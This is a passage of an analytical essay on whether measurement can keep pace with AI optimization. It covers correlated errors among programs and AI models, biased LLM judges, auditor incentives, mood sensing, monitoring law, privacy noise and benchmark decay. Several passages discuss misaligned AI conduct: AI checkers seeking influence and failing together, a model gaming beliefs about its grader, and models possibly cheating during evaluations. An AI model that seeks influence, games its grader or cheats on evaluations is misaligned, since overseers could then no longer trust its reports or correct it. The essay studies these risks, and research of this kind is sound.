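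About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student wrote code that recognised three points on a straight line when the angle between them was zero, but not when it was 180 degrees. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so using programmers from different universities did not prevent them. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. If so, two well-tested systems could each make few errors but share most of them.

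The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that the method was useless. Some of the method's proponents still attacked their work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the experiment had done. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence where failures must be extremely rare. Showing with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion cases would require running about three billion cases with no joint failure.

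### The same experiment with AI programmers

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They had 23 models, run through five coding tools, each attempt the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, 27 of those 48 programs never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If failures had been independent, that would have happened on about 115 inputs.

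Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them when they lie nearly in a line. Changing the programming language or the tool often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

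There were 3.7 times as many joint failures as expected by chance, compared with about ten times as many in 1986, but this does not show that AI programmers are more independent than students. The number expected by chance was 115, mostly because one very faulty program failed 10,469 times. Among the programs written in Pascal, the language the students used, there were 419 joint failures, when about three would be expected by chance.

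Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and counted the inputs on which at least two of the three failed. The average fell from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting the worst program, since the other 47 averaged only 173 failures each. The most any group failed was 419 times, which happened when two of its members shared the mistake about circles.

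### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. This restriction matters because two accurate models will agree most of the time simply by being right. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

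Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

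similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65% of questions. If they agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and a different model architecture did not seem to be enough to prevent it.

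Similarity rose with capability in both studies, though the models date from 2025 or earlier. Errors in the answer keys could explain part of the trend. If a key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and appear to share a mistake. As models make fewer real mistakes, these cases make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

Fewer failures can also get through even as correlation rises. Suppose two models each miss 10% of failures and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, so that both miss the same 4.6% of failures. If their successors each miss 2%, with a correlation of 0.8, both miss only 1.6%. People are safer with the newer pair, but its second model catches only 20% of the failures the first misses, down from 54%.

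### AI judges and the models they resemble

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models rated their own output too generously, so many leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking. To test whether excluding the judge is enough, they had nine models mark written answers from 39 others as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, although the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

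Kim and colleagues show how this can happen without favouritism, by using the judge's own answers as the answer key. Suppose a judge and a model answer 100 questions.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 55 | 5 |
| Model wrong | 25 | 15 |

The model's true score is 60. The judge gives credit for the 55 questions that both it and the model got right, but not for the 5 that only the model got right. It also gives credit wherever both chose the same wrong answer. If they did so on a third of the 15 questions both got wrong, the two errors would cancel out and the judge would score the model at 60. If they did so on 60% of them, the judge would score it at 64.

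When a model is better than the judge, the judge errs in the opposite direction, marking down correct answers that it does not know. This is a problem for using today's trusted models to check much stronger ones. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error against ground truth for each pair of judge and model. The problem is smaller when the judge does not have to rely on its own answer, for example when it can run a program's tests.

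A second opinion from another AI may also do little to help someone the first wrongly rejected. Kim and colleagues had models rank real résumés for a job, then simulated 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but no firm would have interviewed a suitable applicant whom the models all misjudged in the same way.

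### Different models with the same data

Two systems can reason differently and still make the same mistakes because they rely on the same data. If ten different neural networks were trained to estimate wealth from the same surveys and satellite images, a new road could mislead all ten. An AI auditor that reads only police records can find a crime that an officer misclassified, but not one that nobody reported. The household survey can find both, even if the same AI model analyses the survey and the records.

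Separate data may become harder to find as AI spreads. Catalini and colleagues expect AI systems to train increasingly on one another's output, which they compare to making a photocopy of a photocopy. A forecast, an interview summary and an audit report might then look like three sources of evidence even though they all contain the same early mistake.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Even a check with good data and sound methods can fail if the checker gains from a favourable result. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. This gap suggests that some auditors did not take all the readings they reported.

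Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a two-year reform at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund, so the auditors no longer depended on the plants for work. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges' readings.

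Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but the colleges' own readings showed that 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the reform, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

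Pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants in the reform. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of plants within the limits hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants outside the reform. Capping those readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good reason to think the readings were genuine.

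The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, random visits alone would do little if a plant could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

The company that sells an AI auditor needs fees, even though the AI itself does not. Suppose ten products miss between 5% and 30% of violations, and each plant buys the one that reports the fewest. Every plant will choose the product that misses 30%, even if no seller meant to deceive anyone. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the product and paying for it. This may be easier than reforming human auditors, because one good system can check every plant.

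### Automated safeguards under the same pressure

Christiano's worry about automated checks extends beyond who pays for them to whether the checks themselves might seek influence. In Part II of *What failure looks like*, he considers AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training, because a high score is a good way to gain influence. If developers favoured systems that seemed straightforward, seeming straightforward would become the best strategy. Christiano compares efforts to suppress this behaviour to immune systems, and argues that they work only while the suppressor understands more than the system it is trying to suppress. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, he argues, this suppression will have to be automated too. If the automated checks come from machine learning, the same training pressure could lead them to seek influence.

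Many systems could then fail at once. Christiano imagines a war or natural disaster in which one failure sets off others until people cannot recover. A safeguard that had worked thousands of times might fail in such a crisis, and nobody could have predicted the failure from its record.

The argument does not show that this will happen. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and thinks that gradual training might instil the right goals before a system became capable of the strategy. The pressure on a checker also depends on what its developers reward. They could reward it for finding faults that other people then confirm, rather than for completing the task. But the number of confirmed faults is also a proxy, and a checker could raise it by becoming more persuasive. The o3 experiments on reward-seeking suggest that ordinary training can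 make a model act on its beliefs about its grader, and a checker trained in the same way might do so too.

### How large the correlation penalty could be

Catalini and colleagues build shared blind spots into their model. Alignment, τ, changes according to

change in τ = base alignment − η × (m_A − m_H),

where base alignment combines safety research with the values that a model absorbs from human data, and η is how quickly AI drifts from human intent when nobody checks it. If AI does the checking, the correlation penalty, κ, multiplies η. Taken literally, an AI check that closed the measurability gap would leave the penalty nothing to multiply. The penalty therefore makes sense only if the gap in this equation is the one for human checking.

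Measured correlations do not translate directly into a value for κ, but the earlier arithmetic shows why correlation matters. Suppose there are 1,000 failures and each check misses 10%. One check lets 100 through, and a second independent check would reduce this to 10. With a correlation of 0.6, 64 get through, so even a highly correlated second check helps, though much less than an independent one.

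A second check does harm when people trust it too much. Suppose a company assumes that its two checks are independent and expands its use of AI tenfold, so that there are 10,000 failures. It expects 100 to get through, the same number as when it had one check and a tenth of the work, but 640 do. The company could make a similar mistake by dismissing its human inspectors. Catalini and colleagues are right to warn of false confidence, but the harm depends on both the correlation between the checks and how people respond to the second one.

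### Making checks different on purpose

Optimists can also reply that people can deliberately make checks more independent. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers look for ways their backups could fail together and then redesign the backups. With AI, people can test several candidate checkers on cases with known answers and choose a pair that makes different mistakes. The best second checker may be a less accurate model. Suppose the first checker misses 10% of failures. If the second misses 20% but its misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first's, both would miss 3.2% of failures. If the second misses only 10% but the correlation is 0.6, both would miss 6.4%.

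Goel and colleagues provide some evidence that weaker but different models can contribute. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already specialised in the task. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75% to about 82%, passing the smaller models' average of about 79%. The gain was greater when the two models had differed more at the start. The experiment tested training, so it does not directly show that such pairs would catch more failures.

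For a few tasks, one very good check can make independence less important. The proof checker con-leche comes with a proof of its correctness, so its users rely less on having other checkers with different bugs.

A system can be designed to stop and alert a person when two checks disagree. On the Airbus A310, if the outputs of the two programs controlling the flaps differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. At Swedish State Railways, signals turned red if two control programs gave different results. But neither arrangement helps when both programs make the same mistake, so people also need to inspect some of the cases where the checks agree.

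Human inspection of a random sample can show how often two AI checks miss the same faults. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 pieces of work are faulty, and each check misses 10% of the faults but rejects no good work. Of the work that passes both checks, about 0.1% will be faulty if their misses are independent, and about 0.7% if their misses have a correlation of 0.6. If inspectors examined 1,000 randomly chosen pieces that had passed, they would find about one fault in the first case and seven in the second. They would not need to know why the models made the same mistakes, and they would inspect only about 1% of the work that had passed.

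The inspectors must be able to recognise a fault, which they can do for a misclassified crime but not for a 20-year policy whose effects have yet to appear. In other cases a physical measurement can help, as it did in Gujarat, where the colleges took their own samples and did not depend on the plants for pay. Human inspectors should also reach their verdicts before they see the AI's, or they may just agree with it, as respondents in the NORC survey tended to do.

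## What pervasive measurement does to the people measured

The most ambitious use of cheap measurement would be to track people's welfare continuously through devices they already carry. A government might then notice a rise in distress within days rather than in the next annual survey. So far, data from these devices predict moods poorly, and collecting the data can change how people behave and who agrees to take part.

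### Reading moods from phones and watches

A phone can record where its owner goes, how often they call people and how fast they type. A watch adds heart rate and sleep, while cameras, microphones and messages could add facial expressions, tone of voice and choice of words. Researchers call this passive sensing because the person does not have to do anything. But software still has to learn which patterns go with which moods. According to the review *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, depression research takes its ground truth from people's own reports and standard rating scales. Passive sensing therefore estimates what people would say if asked, and any errors in their answers carry over into the estimates.

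*EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how well sensor data predicts the feelings of 282 students at a Korean university. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, groups of students wore Fitbits and installed a recording app on their phones for about four weeks. The app asked how they felt 10 to 15 times a day, and they answered about seven times. Models then used the sensor data to predict whether each answer was high or low for mood, energy, stress and feeling disturbed. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high moment above a randomly chosen low one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

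| Who the model was tested on | Average of the four feelings | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| The same students, later in the study | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| Other students in the same year | 0.568 | 0.554 |
| Students in a different year | 0.542 | 0.525 |

These scores come from the best of many models, so they slightly overstate performance. The last row does not isolate the effect of time, because the devices and questionnaires also changed between years. Still, a real monitoring system would encounter all of these changes at once.

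Other research also finds that models for detecting depression often work poorly on new groups of people. *PULSE* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of 18 algorithms on four datasets, in which many attempts to detect depression in a new dataset did little better than chance. Models adapted to a single country can do much better. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites a study in which location data predicted depression far less well in a large, varied sample than among students. Some studies report accuracy above 90% for detecting anxiety, but *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* notes that the median study has about 60 participants and only 2% of studies test their models on outside data.

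Tracking changes in one person's illness is harder still. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* searched 12,997 articles published between 2012 and 2022 and found nine that followed diagnosed patients for at least 12 weeks. Only one of the nine could distinguish worsening, relapse and recovery. Better data are coming. *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing* describes a project that followed more than 4,000 people with iPhones and Apple Watches for up to a year.

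A signal too weak to show whether one person is stressed might still track stress across a population. At an AUROC of 0.568, a model's scores for stressed and unstressed moments differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation, if the scores are normally distributed. Suppose the share of stressed moments in a country rose from 50% to 60%. The average score would rise by only 0.024 standard deviations, but 27,000 unrelated readings from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. A phone company could collect that many in minutes. But a software update or a wet month that kept people indoors could easily shift the average just as much. More readings would not help distinguish these causes from a real rise in stress, so someone would still have to ask people how they felt.

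In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured the smiles that phone cameras captured during everyday use. More intense smiling was associated with more physical activity and more light exposure, though the estimate for activity only just excluded zero. Even if smiles track happiness now, an app developer who gained from a higher smile score could raise it by showing people more funny videos.

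### Questions that change behaviour

*Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates* (Zwane, Zinman and colleagues, 2011) reports five field studies of whether measurement itself changes people. In each study, researchers surveyed a randomly chosen group and compared its later behaviour with that of people who were not surveyed, using records that did not depend on what anyone said. In the three health studies, being surveyed made people more likely to treat their water or take out medical insurance. In the two studies of small loans, it had no detectable effect on borrowing.

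The World Bank's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation* describes an experiment in the Philippines in which households that had answered a survey were 25% more likely to take out insurance, even when the offer came several months later. At most six of the survey's hundreds of questions were about insurance, so the households were probably not trying to please the researchers. More likely, the questions reminded them of a need they had neglected.

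*Providing Safe Water* (Ahuja, Kremer and Zwane, 2010) describes an experiment in rural Kenya in which interviewers asked randomly chosen households about diarrhoea either every two weeks or every six months. Mothers interviewed every two weeks reported less diarrhoea among their children. Some of the difference may have come from fatigue or a wish to give the right answer, but tests also found chlorine in more of these households' water. The frequent interviews helped the households, but they distorted the measurement enough to change the conclusion about whether protecting springs from contamination improved health.

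Suppose protecting a spring lowers a child's risk of diarrhoea from 20% to 15%, and chlorine lowers it to 10% whether or not the spring is protected. If frequent interviews prompt half of all families to use chlorine, the average risk is 15% at unprotected springs and 12.5% at protected ones. The researchers would measure a benefit of 2.5 percentage points instead of 5, even though every family answered truthfully.

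Passive sensing avoids this problem only once the model no longer needs new ground truth. Until then, participants have to keep answering questions. The students in Zhang and colleagues' study answered seven times a day, about 100 times as often as the Kenyan mothers in the two-week group, and nobody knows whether thinking about their stress that often changed how stressed they were. In *Learning from the experiences of pregnant women participating in a research study*, repeated questionnaires about hygiene led most participants to reflect on their habits and some to change them. One said in an interview, "I was being more careful about my behaviour". The interviews suggest how reactivity works, but they cannot show how large it is without a comparison group.

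The evidence for the most famous example of reactivity is much weaker. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the lighting at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago, where women assembled telephone parts. According to the usual story, output rose after every change, even when the room got darker, because the workers knew they were being studied. Most researchers thought the data had been destroyed, but Levitt and List found them in two archives, as they report in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009).

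The engineers always changed the lights on a Monday, and output rose just as much on Mondays when they changed nothing. In one analysis, output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before they began, but this difference disappeared once Levitt and List allowed for month-to-month changes in each room. Output also responded slightly more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled, than to daylight. Levitt and List call the familiar accounts of the data fictional, though they see hints of a subtler effect. The randomised survey experiments are much better evidence that measurement can change behaviour.

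### Monitoring at work

Employers already collect many of the signals that a welfare monitor would use. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of workers in a meta-analysis of electronic monitoring. Monitored workers were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11), and their performance was virtually the same (−0.01). A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress between workers. The average harm therefore seems small, but monitoring doesn't seem to improve performance.

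Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without a stated purpose was not associated with better performance. Both meta-analyses include studies that only compare monitored workers with others, and employers may choose to monitor jobs that were already stressful, so the combined correlations can't show that monitoring causes stress.

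Experiments can show cause more directly, but their results conflict on whether people would rather be watched by a machine or a person. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found in five experiments that people accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved, because they expected less judgement and so felt freer. In later experiments, however, people felt less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person, and resisted the algorithm more.

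The purpose of the tracking may explain the difference. People seem to like a system that helps them improve, and to dislike one that evaluates them automatically without accounting for their circumstances. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) likewise argues that this loss of context is central to whether online workers comply with surveillance or resist it. People might welcome a watch that privately prompts them to take a break, but not the same watch if it reported to their manager. Experiments of this kind support causal claims about people's first reactions, but not about how they feel after years of tracking.

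### People who hold back or refuse

Surveillance can also affect people who have never agreed to take part in anything. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views fell immediately after news reports in June 2013 revealed that the US government was collecting internet data on a vast scale, and a rising trend became a falling one. This was not a randomized experiment, so other events might explain part of the fall. Even so, records of what people read are better evidence than their answers to questions about whether surveillance would deter them.

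If people search less about terrorism because they are being watched, a government that uses searches to measure public concern could mistake the fall for a loss of interest. Other people change their behavior to score well. An employee who knows that software checks faces for boredom will learn to look interested, and the software will then record an improvement in morale.

Refusal also biases the results, because people who refuse monitoring differ from those who accept it. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* warns that sensing data are missing more often for some social groups than others, and that published models rarely account for this. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are in distress, and half of them agree to monitoring, compared with 80% of everyone else. The monitored group contains 100 people in distress and 640 others, so even a perfectly accurate device would put the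 rate of distress at 13.5% instead of 20%. If news of a data leak then halved participation among people in distress, the measured rate would drop to about 7%, even though the actual rate had not changed.

Privacy and accuracy often go together. An intrusive system can collect far more data than a survey and still give a worse estimate, especially if it frightens away the people it was meant to help.

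### Legal limits

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools and universities from biometric data, such as faces, voices or heart rates. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act makes an exception for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its guidelines, so an employer cannot use it to justify general monitoring for stress or burnout. The ban does not cover systems that detect fatigue in pilots or drivers, because the Commission treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. It also does not cover systems that infer mood only from what employees write, because the content of a message is not biometric data.

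The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left this ban in place. The European Parliament's June press release, *AI Act* (2026), describes measures that help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the EU Council's final approval later that month. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the changes delay some requirements and add restrictions, including on intimate deepfakes made without consent.

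Outside work and education, the main limit is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives health data special protection, so collecting it requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because workers may be afraid to refuse. The rules may change, because the European Commission's November 2025 reform package also covers the GDPR (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). In the United States, Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect voiceprints or face scans.

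These laws prohibit some of the most coercive kinds of welfare monitoring, but they still allow a government to pay willing adults to wear a sensor.

### Smaller samples and added noise

Optimists can reply that most of these harms come from watching everyone all the time, which is unnecessary for measuring a country's welfare. A random sample of 2,000 people who all answer can show the share in distress to within about 2 percentage points, however large the country is. If a country of 50 million adults drew a new sample every month, each adult would be invited about once every 2,000 years on average. The World Bank's post also suggests that surveying more people less often may reduce the effect of the interviews. An AI interview that ends after half an hour is far less intrusive than a device that listens all day.

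Sensors can also collect less data. Researchers can recruit a panel of people who opt in, then use a small random survey to check how the panel differs from everyone else. A phone can analyse its owner's movements and voice on the device and send only a weekly score. In federated learning, phones help train a model without sending their raw data to a central computer. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026) applies this method to moods. It notes that earlier research often relied on small groups or a single region, a weakness this work could help address.

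A score can still reveal something private, so a statistical office can add random noise to its results. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the published figures. For any possible result, it requires that

chance of the result with a person's true answer ≤ e^ε × chance of the result with a different answer.

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, changing one person's answer can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. To publish a count of people in distress, a trusted office can add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the published count will be within three people of the true count 95% of the time.

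People who do not trust the office can have their phones add the noise. At ε = 1, each phone sends the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite 27% of the time. If 20% of people are in distress, about 36% of phones will report distress. The office can estimate the true 20% because it knows the rate of false answers, but with much more error. The table shows the 95% margin of error from noise alone when everyone in the group takes part.

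| Method | Group of 100 | Group of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Office adds noise to one figure | 3 points | 0.003 points |
| Phones add noise to one answer each | 19 points | 0.6 points |
| Office publishes a figure every day for a year | Over 1,000 points | 1.1 points |

The last row uses the simplest method, which divides the same ε between all 365 figures, because each new figure reveals a little more about the same people. More sophisticated methods lose less accuracy. For a city of 100,000, even daily figures remain useful with this privacy protection. For a village of 100, a single figure from a trusted office may be good enough, but daily figures would be useless. The village could publish once a year and learn about problems later, or combine its results with its neighbours' and not know where the problems are.

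Noise does not correct the errors caused by refusal, and it will reassure people only if they believe the office adds it. But it does help against Goodhart's law. A developer who sees each user's mood every hour can train an app to raise the readings. If the developer sees only a noisy monthly average for a city, they cannot tell which of a thousand small changes raised it, so the average is easier to keep as a held-out measure.

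## How fast measurement and optimization have each grown

Whether measurement keeps pace depends on how fast measurement and optimization each grow, but only the growth of optimization is well documented. Several groups track what AI can do, in units such as hours of human work or the share of paid projects completed. Nobody publishes an index of measurement capacity, and it is not obvious what one would count, since a blood test and a crime survey have no unit in common. Expert time is the closest to a shared unit, because hours can express both the difficulty of AI's tasks and the effort of checking them.

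### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task by how long a human expert takes to finish it. It pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a curve fitted to the results gives the model's chance of success at each length. In its simplest form the curve is

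chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks.

Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that the longest time horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 through 2025. The longest horizon then rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Horizons grow a little more than threefold a year if they double every seven months, and eightfold if they double every four. Part of any recent acceleration may come from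 AI itself. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the difference.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how human completion times were treated, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,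 though both are tenfold increases.

Figures from real work are much lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI data in which agents finished 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. The agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those observed at Google.

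METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than most jobs and that AI does worse when people judge the whole result. If real-world horizons were growing as fast as benchmark horizons, doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap would put them about 20 months behind. Naam argues that real-world horizons are also growing more slowly, which would leave more time to improve measurement than the benchmarks suggest.

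### Paid projects and the price of AI work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance jobs, such as redesigning a ring or animating an advertisement, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. That averages about 25 hours and $580 per project.

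The best score was 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* introduced the test in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% by July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 that November. The table converts these scores into numbers of projects, assuming for illustration that every attempt costs $150.

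| | October 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 2.5% | 15.8% | 41.3% |
| Acceptable projects out of 240 | 6 | 38 | 99 |
| Attempts to check per acceptable project | 40 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Cost of attempts per acceptable project | $6,000 | $950 | $360 |

The third row supports the optimists' view, because as AI gets better, a client has to check fewer failures to find each usable result. The total amount of checking still rises if clients order many more projects.

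The Center for AI Safety set a spending limit of $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for other models. The newer models also all had better tools than the first entrants, so some of the improvement came from the set-up. One of the most useful additions was a second AI that inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. This made a cheap check part of the production process, as Wei's argument about verification would predict.

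List prices have fallen more slowly than the cost per acceptable project. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported a 20% cut, from $50 to $40 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model writes. Spending has not fallen as use has become cheaper, and some AI researchers now spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

The two measures of AI's progress can't be converted into each other. On the Remote Labor Index, AI is no more likely to fail at projects that took professionals longer. Brand and Burnham (2026) also caution in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that a high score would not mean AI could do the whole job, because the projects are too self-contained.

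### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

For about 18 months, the best-known test of AI programming was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, a model received a description and the project's code, and its fix had to pass hidden tests. OpenAI built the set in 2024, asking three engineers to review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

The record score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test were responsible. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned,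 and others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out. The flawed problems, about 82 of them, made up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would have scored about 84%.

The models had also been trained on some of the answers. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix and one description from little more than the problem's identification number. The problems were public and developers train models on public code, so this could happen without anyone cheating. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels it "Flawed".

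Even genuine passes could overstate how much of the code was usable. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, which suggests that a score of 60% might mean 30% usable code. (The agents had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human programmer would.) *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented a new test based on whether a maintainer would accept the code. Their company, Cognition, released version 2.0 in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 already scored 49.1% in Anthropic's comparison the following month.

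In the 18 months that SWE-bench Verified was in use, time horizons would have grown about sixfold if they doubled every seven months, or 23-fold if they doubled every four. A worn-out benchmark can be replaced, but replacing this one took long enough for what it measured to change a great deal.

### The cost of testing longer tasks

By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had few tasks that long, and it often had to estimate how long they took humans instead of measuring it. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added longer tasks in a November update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as the update is called, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

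Computing power is a small part of the difficulty of evaluating a model. The roughly 1,000 runs in one evaluation should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

Measuring how long humans take is a bigger problem. Suppose METR wanted ten new 40-hour tasks, each with three timed attempts. Those attempts would take 1,200 hours of expert work. If horizons doubled every four months, the tasks would have to be 320 hours long a year later, and timing them would take 9,600 hours. In this case, optimization and measurement can both be expressed in hours of human work, and the work needed to establish the ground truth grows exactly as fast as the ability it is meant to measure. Eventually more money would not solve the problem, because someone working 40 hours a week needs about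 four months for a 700-hour task, and the horizon would double before the first attempt was finished.

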